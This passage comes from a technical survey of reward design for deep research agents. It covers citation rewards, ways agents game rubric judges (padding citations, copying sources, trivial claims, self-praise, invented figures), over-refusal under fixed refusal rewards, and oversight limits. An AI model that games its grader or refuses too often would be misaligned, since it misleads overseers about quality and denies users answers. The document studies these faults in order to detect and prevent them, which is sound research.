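2. The program collects what the agent read from the pages it cites, and the judge decides whether this text fully supports each remaining fact.
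3. The program starts from the answer and keeps only the supported facts that connect to it through shared entities.

The rubric reward is the share of facts that pass all three checks. Suppose the response names N, P and U and has sources for facts 1, 3 and 4, but not for fact 2, which says who founded the newspaper. Facts 3 and 4 pass because they also connect to the university. Fact 1 is true and has a source, but it fails because only fact 2 could connect the newspaper to the answer. The reward is therefore 2/4. Without the connection check, the agent could earn credit for an unrelated newspaper and graduate.

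C-GRPO, the training method built on CaRR, gives each rollout the reward

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_o + \alpha\,R_o\,\frac{R_r}{\max R_r},$$

where $R_o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $R_r$ is the rubric reward, and the maximum is over the rollouts on the same question. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a wrong answer earns 0 however good its citations are. A correct answer earns 0.7 without evidence and 1 with the best evidence in its group. If another rollout supported all four facts, the example would earn 0.85.

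### Results and ablations

Zhang, Lv and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 2,234 synthetic questions. They let the agents work with up to 64,000 tokens of text during training and tested them with up to 128,000. These are the average accuracies on four benchmarks of short-answer search questions, including BrowseComp and GAIA:

| Training | 4B, 64,000 tokens | 4B, 128,000 tokens | 30B, 64,000 tokens | 30B, 128,000 tokens |
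|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| Plus GRPO, correct answers only | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Plus C-GRPO | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

Rewarding only correct answers helped at the length used in training, but made both models slightly worse at the longer length than they were before training. The agents had learned to search less and skip some of the checking. Agents trained with C-GRPO made more tool calls as training went on and benefited more from the extra length.

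The improvement in evidence was smaller. BrowseComp questions that all the 30B agents answered correctly had 10.1 facts on average. The best agent, trained with C-GRPO, named the entities in 8.2 of these facts, had support for 6.6 and connected only 5.2, about half of the total, to the answer. The agent trained by imitation alone named the entities in 8.0, had support for 6.2 and connected 4.5.

The ablations, experiments that change one part of the method at a time, used the 4B model with the longer limit:

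| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 36.6 |
| Without requiring names | 34.3 |
| Without requiring a connection to the answer | 31.9 |
| Rubric reward for wrong answers too | 27.1 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 30.8 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 32.4 |

Rewarding wrong answers for their evidence did worse than ignoring evidence. When few rollouts in a group are correct, a well-sourced wrong answer can score above the group's average, and the update then makes that answer more likely. The connection check also matters a lot. But none of these versions removes only the citation requirement, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from citations. An agent might benefit almost as much from partial credit for naming the right entities.

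Human reviewers checked the judge's verdicts on 10 rollouts and agreed with 95.1% of those on citation support. The rollouts came from the 30B model before reinforcement learning, so the check can't show whether the judge stays accurate once the policy has adapted to it.

The agents also wrote reports for DeepResearch Bench, where C-GRPO raised the 30B model's RACE score from 37.5 to 42.0, compared with 39.3 for GRPO that rewarded only correct answers. This is encouraging because the training used only short answers, but RACE scores don't show whether the citations improved. Applying CaRR directly to reports would be harder. Zhang, Lv and colleagues say their method relies on questions that already contain the facts to check, while open-ended questions often leave their requirements unstated.

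### Does the citation reward make a difference?

Shao and colleagues split one of DR Tulu's training runs into two branches, one with the citation reward and one without, and found that they performed comparably. They attribute DR Tulu's gains to the rubric score. This seems to conflict with CaRR's results and with the effort Zhu and colleagues put into their citation formula.

The citation scores on ScholarQA-CS2 help a little:

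| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu after 1,000 steps | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| DR Tulu after 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| DeepRubric after imitation | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric after 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 77.4 | 43.1 |

DR Tulu's citation reward was on for the first 650 steps of its main run. Citations had improved greatly by step 1,000. By step 1,900, with the reward presumably still off, citation precision and recall had each fallen by about 2 points, while the report's coverage of required points had risen from 84.8% to 89.6%. This is consistent with the reward teaching the agent to cite accurately early on, and the agent mostly keeping the habit afterwards. If the two branches split after the agent had learned to cite, we would expect them to have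 similar results, and those results wouldn't show that the agent could have learned without the reward.

An average over benchmarks can also hide a change in citation quality. Citations count for half of the score on only one of DR Tulu's four benchmarks, so if citation precision and recall both fell by 10 points, the overall average would drop by just 1.25 points.

With the citation reward switched off, DR Tulu's training still provides some incentive to cite well. The format reward gives credit for including a citation, and the criteria added during training can concern citations.

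CaRR was also compared with a weaker baseline, a reward based only on whether the answer was right, so almost any sensible partial credit might have helped. DR Tulu's rubric already gives detailed feedback, which leaves less for a citation reward to add. The DeepRubric experiments can't isolate the effect of the citation reward, because they compared rubrics and kept that reward the same.

A better test would start two runs from the same imitation model, never use the citation reward in one of them, and compare citation precision and recall. Until someone publishes such a test, a developer who cares about citations should probably keep the reward, at least early in training, but shouldn't expect it to improve the rest of the report.

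### Copying the source word for word

The easiest way to write a claim that a snippet supports is to copy the snippet. The citation will be accurate, but the report becomes a string of excerpts that the reader has to piece together. DeepRubric's instructions for the judge may encourage copying, since they describe the text of a fully supported claim as "almost identical" to its source. A careful summary of three paragraphs could then score lower than one copied sentence.

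Shao and colleagues give copying as an example of a fault that DR Tulu's growing rubric can penalise by adding a criterion. But if all eight reports in a group contain copied text, they score the same on the new criterion and the software drops it. Rewording the judge's instructions to give accurate paraphrases full marks would remove some of the incentive to copy.

### Citing every retrieved page

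DR Tulu and DeepRubric join all the snippets cited for a claim into one text before judging them. An agent could therefore attach ten search results to every sentence, and the claim would pass if any one of them supported it. Unlike citation precision on a benchmark, the precision score in these rewards doesn't penalise the other nine. Both agents score around 90% for precision on ScholarQA-CS2, so they don't seem to have exploited this much.

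CaRR reads at most 20 cited URLs per response. This limits the harm from padding responses with extra citations but still allows a lot of padding, because CaRR's agents cited only about four pages on average.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, penalise the padding itself. Their agent answers short questions from Wikipedia, and a judge compares its citations with a list of the facts needed for the answer. The judge scores coverage, the share of those facts that the citations contain, and rates how many citations are irrelevant or repeat one another. The penalty $R_{\text{red}}$ is 0 if there are none. It rises from 0.25 for a small share to 0.5 for roughly a quarter to a half, and to 1 above that. The advantage of a rollout is

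$$A = 2\,z(R) + 3\,z(R_{\text{cov}}) - z(R_{\text{red}}),$$

where $R$ is the reward for the answer and $z$ standardises each score within the group, as GRPO does with rewards.

Coverage counts three times as much as the penalty, so if citing everything puts a rollout one standard deviation above the mean on both, the agent still gains 2. The penalty therefore mainly discourages citations that add no coverage, including a second source that corroborates a fact already cited. Losing corroboration hardly matters for a short Wikipedia question, but a report that takes a publisher's follower count from the publisher itself should ideally cite an independent source as well.

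### Making only safe, trivial claims

An agent can also raise its citation score by making less informative claims. For example, it could replace a difficult claim about which protocol suits small publishers with a linked statement that Mastodon is a social network. DeepRubric's test for trivially short passages wouldn't catch this, because a passage needs only about four words and 18 characters to pass.

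Sentences that need no source, such as transitions, raise the average even more, since each one scores a full 1. Adding ten more transitions to the 50-claim report raises its average $F_1$ from 0.72 to 0.77 without improving a single citation. The rubric score partly offsets this, because a report full of transitions covers fewer criteria. CaRR avoids the problem by dividing by the number of facts in a fixed list instead of the number of claims the agent makes. That only works if someone knows beforehand which facts a good answer needs.

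The extreme form of playing safe is refusing to answer, the main subject of the study by Zhang, Fan and colleagues. Refusing is right when the evidence is missing, and a reward that gives 0 for both a wrong answer and an honest "not enough information" encourages guessing. But a small fixed reward for refusing can make a model refuse far too often. In the study, a model trained without an imitation stage and given 0.05 for each refusal refused 99.9% of the questions.

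They therefore tie the reward for refusing to the difficulty of the question. If $p$ is the share of attempts that an earlier version of the agent got right, refusing earns

$$1 - p^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call courage. With $\gamma = 1$, refusing pays more than trying when the chance of success is below 50%. With $\gamma = 0.2$, their preferred setting, the threshold is about 25%. The software also lowers the reward when the agent refuses more often than expected, and raises it when the agent refuses too rarely.

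With an imitation stage and $\gamma = 0.2$, the agent refused 19.2% of questions, compared with 1.2% without a reward for refusing. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. With a fixed reward of 0.2, the share of all questions answered correctly fell further, to 48.8%.

Deciding when to refuse is harder for an agent that writes reports, because it may have good evidence for most of the report and none for one section. Ideally, it would say in that section that it lacks good evidence, and still write the rest. The method sets one refusal reward for a whole question, so it would need changes to teach this.

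### Unreliable sources and missing evidence

Like the citation checks in benchmarks, these rewards don't measure whether a source is reliable or whether the agent left out contrary evidence. Training could make an agent's choice of sources worse. A press release or a content farm often states a claim in one plain sentence, which makes it easy for the judge to find support, while a careful study spreads the same point over several qualified paragraphs. An agent trained on the judge's decisions may therefore learn to cite the press release or content farm instead of the study.

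The rewards also make it slightly safer to leave out contrary evidence, because mentioning it adds another claim that the judge might reject.

Training software could catch some of these omissions because it already stores everything the agent retrieved. A judge could search the retrieved snippets for passages that contradict the report and lower the reward if it finds any. But this might teach the agent to avoid searches that could turn up contrary evidence, and it wouldn't reveal evidence the agent never looked for.

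## How training exploits the grader, and the remedies tried

An agent's training score can keep rising while its reports get worse. The cause may be the judge or the rubric. Suppose the rubric for the Fediverse report requires it to name a publisher that joined and describe the result. If the report states only that several publishers grew, and the judge gives it full marks, the judge has misread the criterion, and a better judge would fix the problem. But if the report meets the criterion and also contains ten invented figures about other publishers, even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can give it full marks, because no criterion covers those figures.

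### Why training increases the bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon.$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of the response, $B$ is bias, meaning credit the judge consistently gives for something other than quality, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. In this framework, reward hacking means that average bias rises during training while average true quality stays flat or falls. $B$ represents the judge's own preferences, but an omission in the rubric has much the same effect.

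Noise in the grader's scores mostly cancels out over many updates because it favours a different report each time. But if the grader is biased towards a particular habit, it rewards that habit consistently, so GRPO reinforces the habit just as it would a real improvement.

A simplified calculation shows why the problem tends to appear late. Suppose quality and bias vary independently among the reports on a question, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_B$. The share of the expected rise in score that comes from bias is then roughly

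$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_B^2}.$$

If $\sigma_q$ is 0.20 and $\sigma_B$ is 0.05, 6% of the rise in score comes from bias. Once the policy has learned to meet most of the rubric's criteria, its reports differ less in quality. If $\sigma_q$ falls to 0.05, half of any further rise comes from bias.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

True quality can't be observed directly, so researchers estimate it with stronger judges that have no influence on training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. For each subject, they did one training run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses on the same criteria. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the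 panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers computed the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

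The rise may partly come from how the measure works. It covers only new credit, so once real improvement slows, the judge's random errors make up a larger share of that credit, even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit anything. The HealthBench results are better evidence of exploitation. The medical model trained with the weak judge peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

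The judges mostly made ordinary grading mistakes. Of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, 36% had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited a point that the response only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. For example, a judge might credit a report with discussing the cost of moderation when it only mentions moderation. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges and throughout training, but the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes.

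In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a steeper decline with Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu started. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. On ResearchQA, Claude's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. On HealthBench-Hard, it peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, so strictness alone doesn't explain why Claude's scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

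ResearchQA's subject matter is close to that of deep research, but the policies in both studies answered without searching and did not write reports with dozens of citations.

### Meeting more criteria with worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether a good judge is enough. They had the panel compare responses from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

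The likely reason is that these rubrics mostly reward a response for containing things, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting. Criteria of this kind made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check correctness or forbid something made up 8.6%. Training raised the share of the first kind that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, and lowered the share of the second kind from 51.6% to 49.6%. At these weights, the first change adds about 13 points to the total score and the second subtracts less than 0.2, so a trainer who watches only the total would hardly notice the decline.

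The responses also became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The evidence that the rubric caused this is correlational, and each run had only one random seed. The panel's preference without a rubric isn't ground truth either, but its choice of the shorter responses is striking because LLM judges tend to favour long ones.

Research agents have a similar incentive, because rubrics for reports also focus on coverage. Accuracy could suffer less, since an agent can look up each extra fact instead of relying on memory. But the added length could be a bigger problem, because readers don't expect a research report to be short.

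### Rubrics for questions that the evidence can't answer

A rubric can overlook a false claim or even require one. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 169 tasks, each with a question and a small set of documents that don't contain the answer. One question asks for a single exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer that explained the lack of evidence scored 36.

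Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible on it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored that answer and an honest one. A rubric counted as exploited if the high-scoring answer did at least as well as the honest one and violated a prepared list of what the documents permit. The share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for those by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rates were 36% to 98%, while rubrics based on the prepared lists were exploited on none. Telling the rubric writers to guard against overclaiming didn't close the gap.

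The exact rates don't mean much because they depend on how the final check is set up. When Qin and colleagues changed only that setup, keeping one model's rubrics, answers and scores the same, the rate on the 45 tasks rose from 33% to 76% or 67%, depending on the new setup. They also didn't train a policy. Opus 5 could read the rubric, which a policy can't, but a policy can try thousands of answers and learn from the scores.

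The tasks are still closer to deep research than most, because answers must stay within what the sources support. For example, someone might ask an agent how much a new heat pump will save in a Sacramento house when no field data exist. If the rubric requires a dollar figure, training will favour reports that give one.

### Which flaws a policy finds first

In an ordinary training run, the grader has many biases, and nobody knows when the policy began to exploit any of them. Wang and colleagues therefore planted one bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks from the VerInstruct dataset and health questions from HealthBench. The reward was a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response had a chosen feature. They used the rubric score alone to estimate quality.

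The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. The odds ratio in the table shows whether the feature was, early in training, more common in successful responses (above 1) or unsuccessful ones (below 1).

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began | Benchmark score, with and without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 / 33.3 |
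| VerInstruct | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 / 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 / 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Words of blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 / 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 / 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 / 47.4 |

In both sets of tasks, the policy was quicker to exploit features that already occurred in good responses. Self-praise appeared last and did the most damage, leaving both models worse than before training. These results suggest that the first features a policy exploits will look like good practice. In a research report, these might be extra headings, confident summaries or additional figures. Trainers can't use the results to predict when exploitation will begin, because they come from only six runs with large, artificial bonuses.

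Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict the first exploited flaw before training. A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the pattern and the judge sometimes rewards it. They therefore multiply the two rates:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f,$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ the share of responses that show the pattern, and $f$ the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern with $p = 2\%$ and $f = 60\%$ earns about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. One with $p = 0.5\%$ and $f = 90\%$ earns about 1.2, even though the judge is more easily fooled by it.

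One study trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, using judges that compared its answers to stored ones. Some judges marked degenerate answers, such as a lone symbol, as correct. The model exploited these flaws in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6.

All 12 cases involved hard problems. In GRPO, if the judge accepts only one response in a group of eight, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 for each accepted response if it accepts six. An undeserved reward therefore has the most influence when the policy can't yet do the task.

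These experiments were very different from writing research reports, and the patterns were so rare in natural responses (19 in 174,760) that the researchers had to add them through fine-tuning. But the reasoning depends on GRPO rather than on maths. Before training a research agent, a developer could sample a few hundred reports, list the common habits, and have people check how often the judge gives each one undeserved credit. The list should start with habits that are both common and often over-credited.

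### DR Tulu's reward and its benchmark scores

DR Tulu is the best available test on long research reports. The version that skipped the imitation stage, which had a higher training reward but lower benchmark scores than the normal one, also searched much more often. Shao and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the mismatch:

- The benchmark rubrics may cover qualities that the training rubrics rarely test.
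- The policy may have learned what GPT-4.1-mini likes, while other models grade most of the benchmarks.
- A weak model may write eight poor reports on a question, so the judge ends up choosing between them on superficial features.

The third cause fits the calculation above, since bias matters most when reports differ little in quality. Nobody has tested which cause is the main one. Among runs from the same starting model, however, benchmark scores usually improved as the reward rose. The training reward is therefore more useful for following one run than for comparing runs that started from different models.

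The finished DR Tulu shows no sign of a collapse like the one in the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, since all its benchmark scores rose. Its relevance score on ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 91.0% to 98.8% during reinforcement learning, whereas relevance fell in the medical experiment. Training may have mildly favored coverage, because depth on DeepResearch Bench rose by 9.2 points and readability by only 2.9.

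The growing rubrics added at most about 2 points, so they can't fully explain the difference. The imitation stage, the search tools or a better judge may have helped. The other studies show that judges and rubrics can fail in these ways on open-ended tasks, but those studies are a poor basis for predicting how soon or how badly a research agent will go wrong.

### Signs to watch for during training

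No single measurement is reliable, but a trainer should look into any of these:

- The training judge's score rises while the score from a judge outside training levels off or falls.
- Reports get longer and make more claims, but fewer of the claims hold up.
- Scores rise on criteria that ask for content and fall on those that check correctness or forbid something.
- Reports on different questions start to share the same structure and phrases. Yang, Guo and colleagues saw this late in training.
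- Reports include more sentences about their own thoroughness or quality.

Sudden changes in reward can also have operational causes. DR Tulu's reward fell when the search credits ran out and jumped near step 2,000 after a restart.

Comparing reports from different stages of training helps, because a report with a bad habit can look fine by itself. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for habits that have become more common. Across their six runs, its best version estimated when exploitation began to within 20 steps of the reference on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so this test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

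### Better judges and negative criteria

The simplest remedy is a stronger judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, the decline in overall quality shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The stronger judge costs more, and quality still declined in both subjects.

Negative criteria could address that remaining decline, but there is little evidence for them. In DR Tulu's small trial, added criteria made irrelevant code rarer, but the trial covered a single request, and Mahmoud and colleagues leave a controlled test to future work. Blocking one pattern can also lead the policy to exploit another, as happened in each of four runs where Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern. A trainer who adds a negative criterion should therefore keep looking for new problems.

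### Changing the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues remove a random part of the rubric at each training step. All responses to a question get the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A habit that satisfies only one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is missing. These are Claude Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria removed | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
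|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The method slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the score of the model trained with half the criteria still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. The method adds almost no overhead, but it can't help with faults that the full rubric doesn't cover.

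DR Tulu's method can cover such faults by adding new criteria. It is the only one of these remedies with results on long reports, though its gain there was small.

A developer can also repair the rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric so that the response loses points. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

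On nine sets of paired responses, covering subjects such as maths, coding and safety, the repaired rubrics gave the better response the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the best competing method. Asking for improvements without looking for exploitable defects gave 72.8%, so looking for those defects seems to help. Models trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

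None of these tests used research reports. The method should transfer well to faults that a judge can detect from the text, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow. It would probably miss an invented follower count, because the judge that confirms defects would have no real number to compare it with. Giving that judge search tools might help, at a higher cost.

### A second judge, kept out of training

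In the ResearchQA experiment, stopping training at the right time would have helped more than changing the rubric. The ordinary model's best checkpoint scored 67.5, while the model trained with half the criteria removed averaged 57.4 late in training. The 67.5 is slightly inflated because the same judge picked the best checkpoint and graded it, but that can't explain a 10-point gap.

A trainer needs a second judge that the policy never trains against, preferably from another company, to know when to stop training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, a price that is affordable for occasional checks but not for every rollout. The second judge should also compare some reports from early and late in training without the rubric, because if it only applies the same criteria more carefully, it will miss whatever the rubric omits.

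Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write ten responses, and compute how likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric. If that likelihood stops rising, the policy has probably stopped learning the rubric's criteria. The signal closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its peak came within 100 steps of the panel's in all four runs. It would be harder to use on a research agent, whose reports also depend on what it finds. It also can't reveal an omission in the rubric, since it measures only how well the policy has learned that rubric.

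### Expert reading

None of these studies measured how much periodic expert reading improves a trained policy. It could help because experts can notice faults that neither the rubric nor any judge covers. An expert who spent 16 minutes on each report would need about 27 hours to read 20 reports from each of five checkpoints. Sixteen minutes is long enough to notice padding or a weak conclusion, but not to check the citations.

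Experts should also grade some new reports on the judge's criteria, because an earlier test of the judge may no longer apply. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge for software projects that its developers tuned until it agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 examples. On the full set of 54, it agreed on only 51.9%. Some of that drop could be chance, given so few examples, but a judge's agreement on a small sample used for tuning also overstates its agreement on other examples. Training may also change the policy's reports so much that they no longer resemble the ones on which experts first approved the judge.

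## Overseeing reports that no reader can check in full

Expert readers can catch what a judge and a rubric both miss, but they can't check every claim in a long report. This raises a more general worry about oversight, meaning people's ability to tell good output from bad well enough to correct or train a model. The argument has four steps:

1. Feedback makes a model more truthful only if false claims lower a report's rating.
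2. Raters find false claims only where they check.
3. Longer reports leave more claims unchecked.
4. Training on the ratings therefore favours reports that look sound, whether or not they are.

LLM judges now do most of the rating and can check every cited claim against a stored snippet. But people still have to find out whether the judges are right, and readers must decide whether to believe the report.

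### Do false claims lower the rating?

Ordinary users seem to penalise answers very little for bad citations. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' choices between pairs of answers from models that search the web, and found that users tended to prefer answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a similar pattern in votes on literature reviews, where the number of citations was almost decisive if one review had clearly more. But in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), the preference for more citations disappeared when both answers cited at least one news source, although users still preferred longer answers.

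*SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions and found that they clearly preferred answers whose citations were relevant and correctly attributed. Longer answers also had less of an advantage with them than with Search Arena's voters (a coefficient of 0.14 against 0.33).

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, controlling for the length and content of the answers. When an answer's lead in the number of citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in the diversity of its sources raised that chance by 1.8 points. In a second dataset of 169 comparisons, annotators penalised answers whose inline citations didn't match the reference list, a fault anyone can see without opening a source.

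The four LLM judges in the same study reacted more strongly to diverse citations than people did, by 5 to 8 points, even though they couldn't open any of the sources. A trainer who uses such a judge to predict human preferences may therefore reward the appearance of broad research more than people do.

These results are all correlations, measured on answers much shorter than a deep research report. They are stronger evidence for the first step of the argument when a fault is visible only on the cited page than when it is visible in the answer itself.

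### How much can a rater check?

Raters can spot some errors without opening a source, such as a number that contradicts another section, but they can't spot others, such as an invented follower count. At 3 minutes per link, checking the 113 links in a typical Gemini report from 2025 would take more than five and a half hours, and checking the 41 in an OpenAI report would take about two.

How long checking actually takes depends heavily on the task. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026), two staff members reviewed dossiers that an agent had compiled on medical researchers' careers. They opened the source of every finding and took a median of 14 minutes for a dossier of about 44 findings. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers researched whether single sentences written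 by Google's Gemini were accurate. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists spent over 400 hours judging 944 claims from deep research reports, including repeat visits to disputed claims.

| Task | Time per item | Time for 113 items |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing dossier findings (Arvan and colleagues) | 19 seconds | 36 minutes |
| Fact-checking single sentences, first round (Jain and colleagues) | 2.4 minutes | 4.5 hours |
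| Fact-checking single sentences, later rounds (Jain and colleagues) | 4.1 to 4.6 minutes | 8 to 9 hours |
| Judging specialist claims, all rounds (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues) | 25 minutes | 48 hours |

Three minutes is therefore a fair guess for simple facts but far too low for specialist claims. The dossiers show that people can check everything when each finding is short and has one source beside it. Even so, of the 93 findings that at least one reviewer rejected, the other reviewer had accepted 62. Many of these disagreements were about what counts as impact, but a single quick review still passes findings that a second reviewer would reject.

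Longer reports also tend to have more to check. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined reports of 1,500 to 4,000 words and found that the longer ones generally cited more references. A rater who has one hour and needs 3 minutes per link can check 20 links, which is about half of the links in the OpenAI report but only 18% of those in the Gemini report.

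### What a random sample finds

Suppose a report has $n$ claims, of which $b$ are bad, and the rater checks $k$ of them at random. If the rater recognises every bad claim they check, the chance of finding at least one is

$$P = 1 - \binom{n-b}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If 5 of a report's 100 claims are bad, a rater who checks 10 at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one bad claim. To raise that chance to 95%, the rater has to check 45 claims, which takes more than two hours at 3 minutes each.

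A single decisive error is much harder to catch. If the report's advice depends on one false claim among 100, a rater who checks 10 claims has a 10% chance of finding it, and would need to check 95 for a 95% chance.

Training also requires the rater to tell better reports from worse ones. Suppose one report has 5 bad claims among 100 and another has 10, and the rater checks 10 claims in each. The rater will find more errors in the worse report 48% of the time, the same number in both 35% of the time (usually none or one each), and more in the better report 17% of the time. A rater who relied on this sample would often have to choose on other grounds, such as how well each report reads.

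These sampling errors are random, so they partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. They slow learning but don't by themselves favour false claims. Training goes wrong when the rater's other reasons for preferring a report consistently favour something besides accuracy.

### Specialists checking claims in their own fields

The sampling arithmetic assumes that raters recognise a bad claim once they check it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions on subjects they had published on. Three agents, one from OpenAI, one from Google and one open-source, wrote reports on the questions, and the student chose one report from each agent to check. The test set has 15 reports, which suggests that only five students took part.

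The researchers hid claims with known answers among the others and told the students that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

That number doesn't measure how often an expert errs when reading an ordinary report, because the researchers used about four unsupported claims for every supported one and made the unsupported ones by planting errors in real sentences. For example, they changed the share of soil bacteria that carry a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300, and in another case they swapped the findings of two papers. Of the 143 hidden claims in the test set, 120 had planted errors, so someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%.

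If the other 23 claims were all supported, a score of 60.8% means that the students caught roughly 53% to 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many supported claims they wrongly rejected. Among the test claims without planted errors, 27% were unsupported. A student who caught 53% of errors and never rejected a supported claim would judge about 87% of those claims correctly. The same student could therefore score 61% or 87%, depending on the mix of supported and unsupported claims.

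The 27% isn't a typical error rate for reports either, because the researchers chose important claims and claims that an AI checker had flagged.

For oversight, the share of errors that raters catch matters more than their overall accuracy. If a rater recognises only 60% of the bad claims they check, rather than all of them, the chance of finding at least one of 5 bad claims with 10 checks drops from 42% to 27%. Raters may also get worse over time. In a pilot, researchers saw even initially highly focused annotators lose attention over long sessions.

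### Letting AI verifiers argue with the specialists

After the students judged the claims alone, an AI verifier judged the same claims. When it disagreed with a student, the student read its reasons and evidence and decided whether to change their own verdict. The researchers call this procedure Audit-then-Score, because the students settle disputed labels before the verifier is scored against them. They repeated it with two stronger verifiers. The students' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

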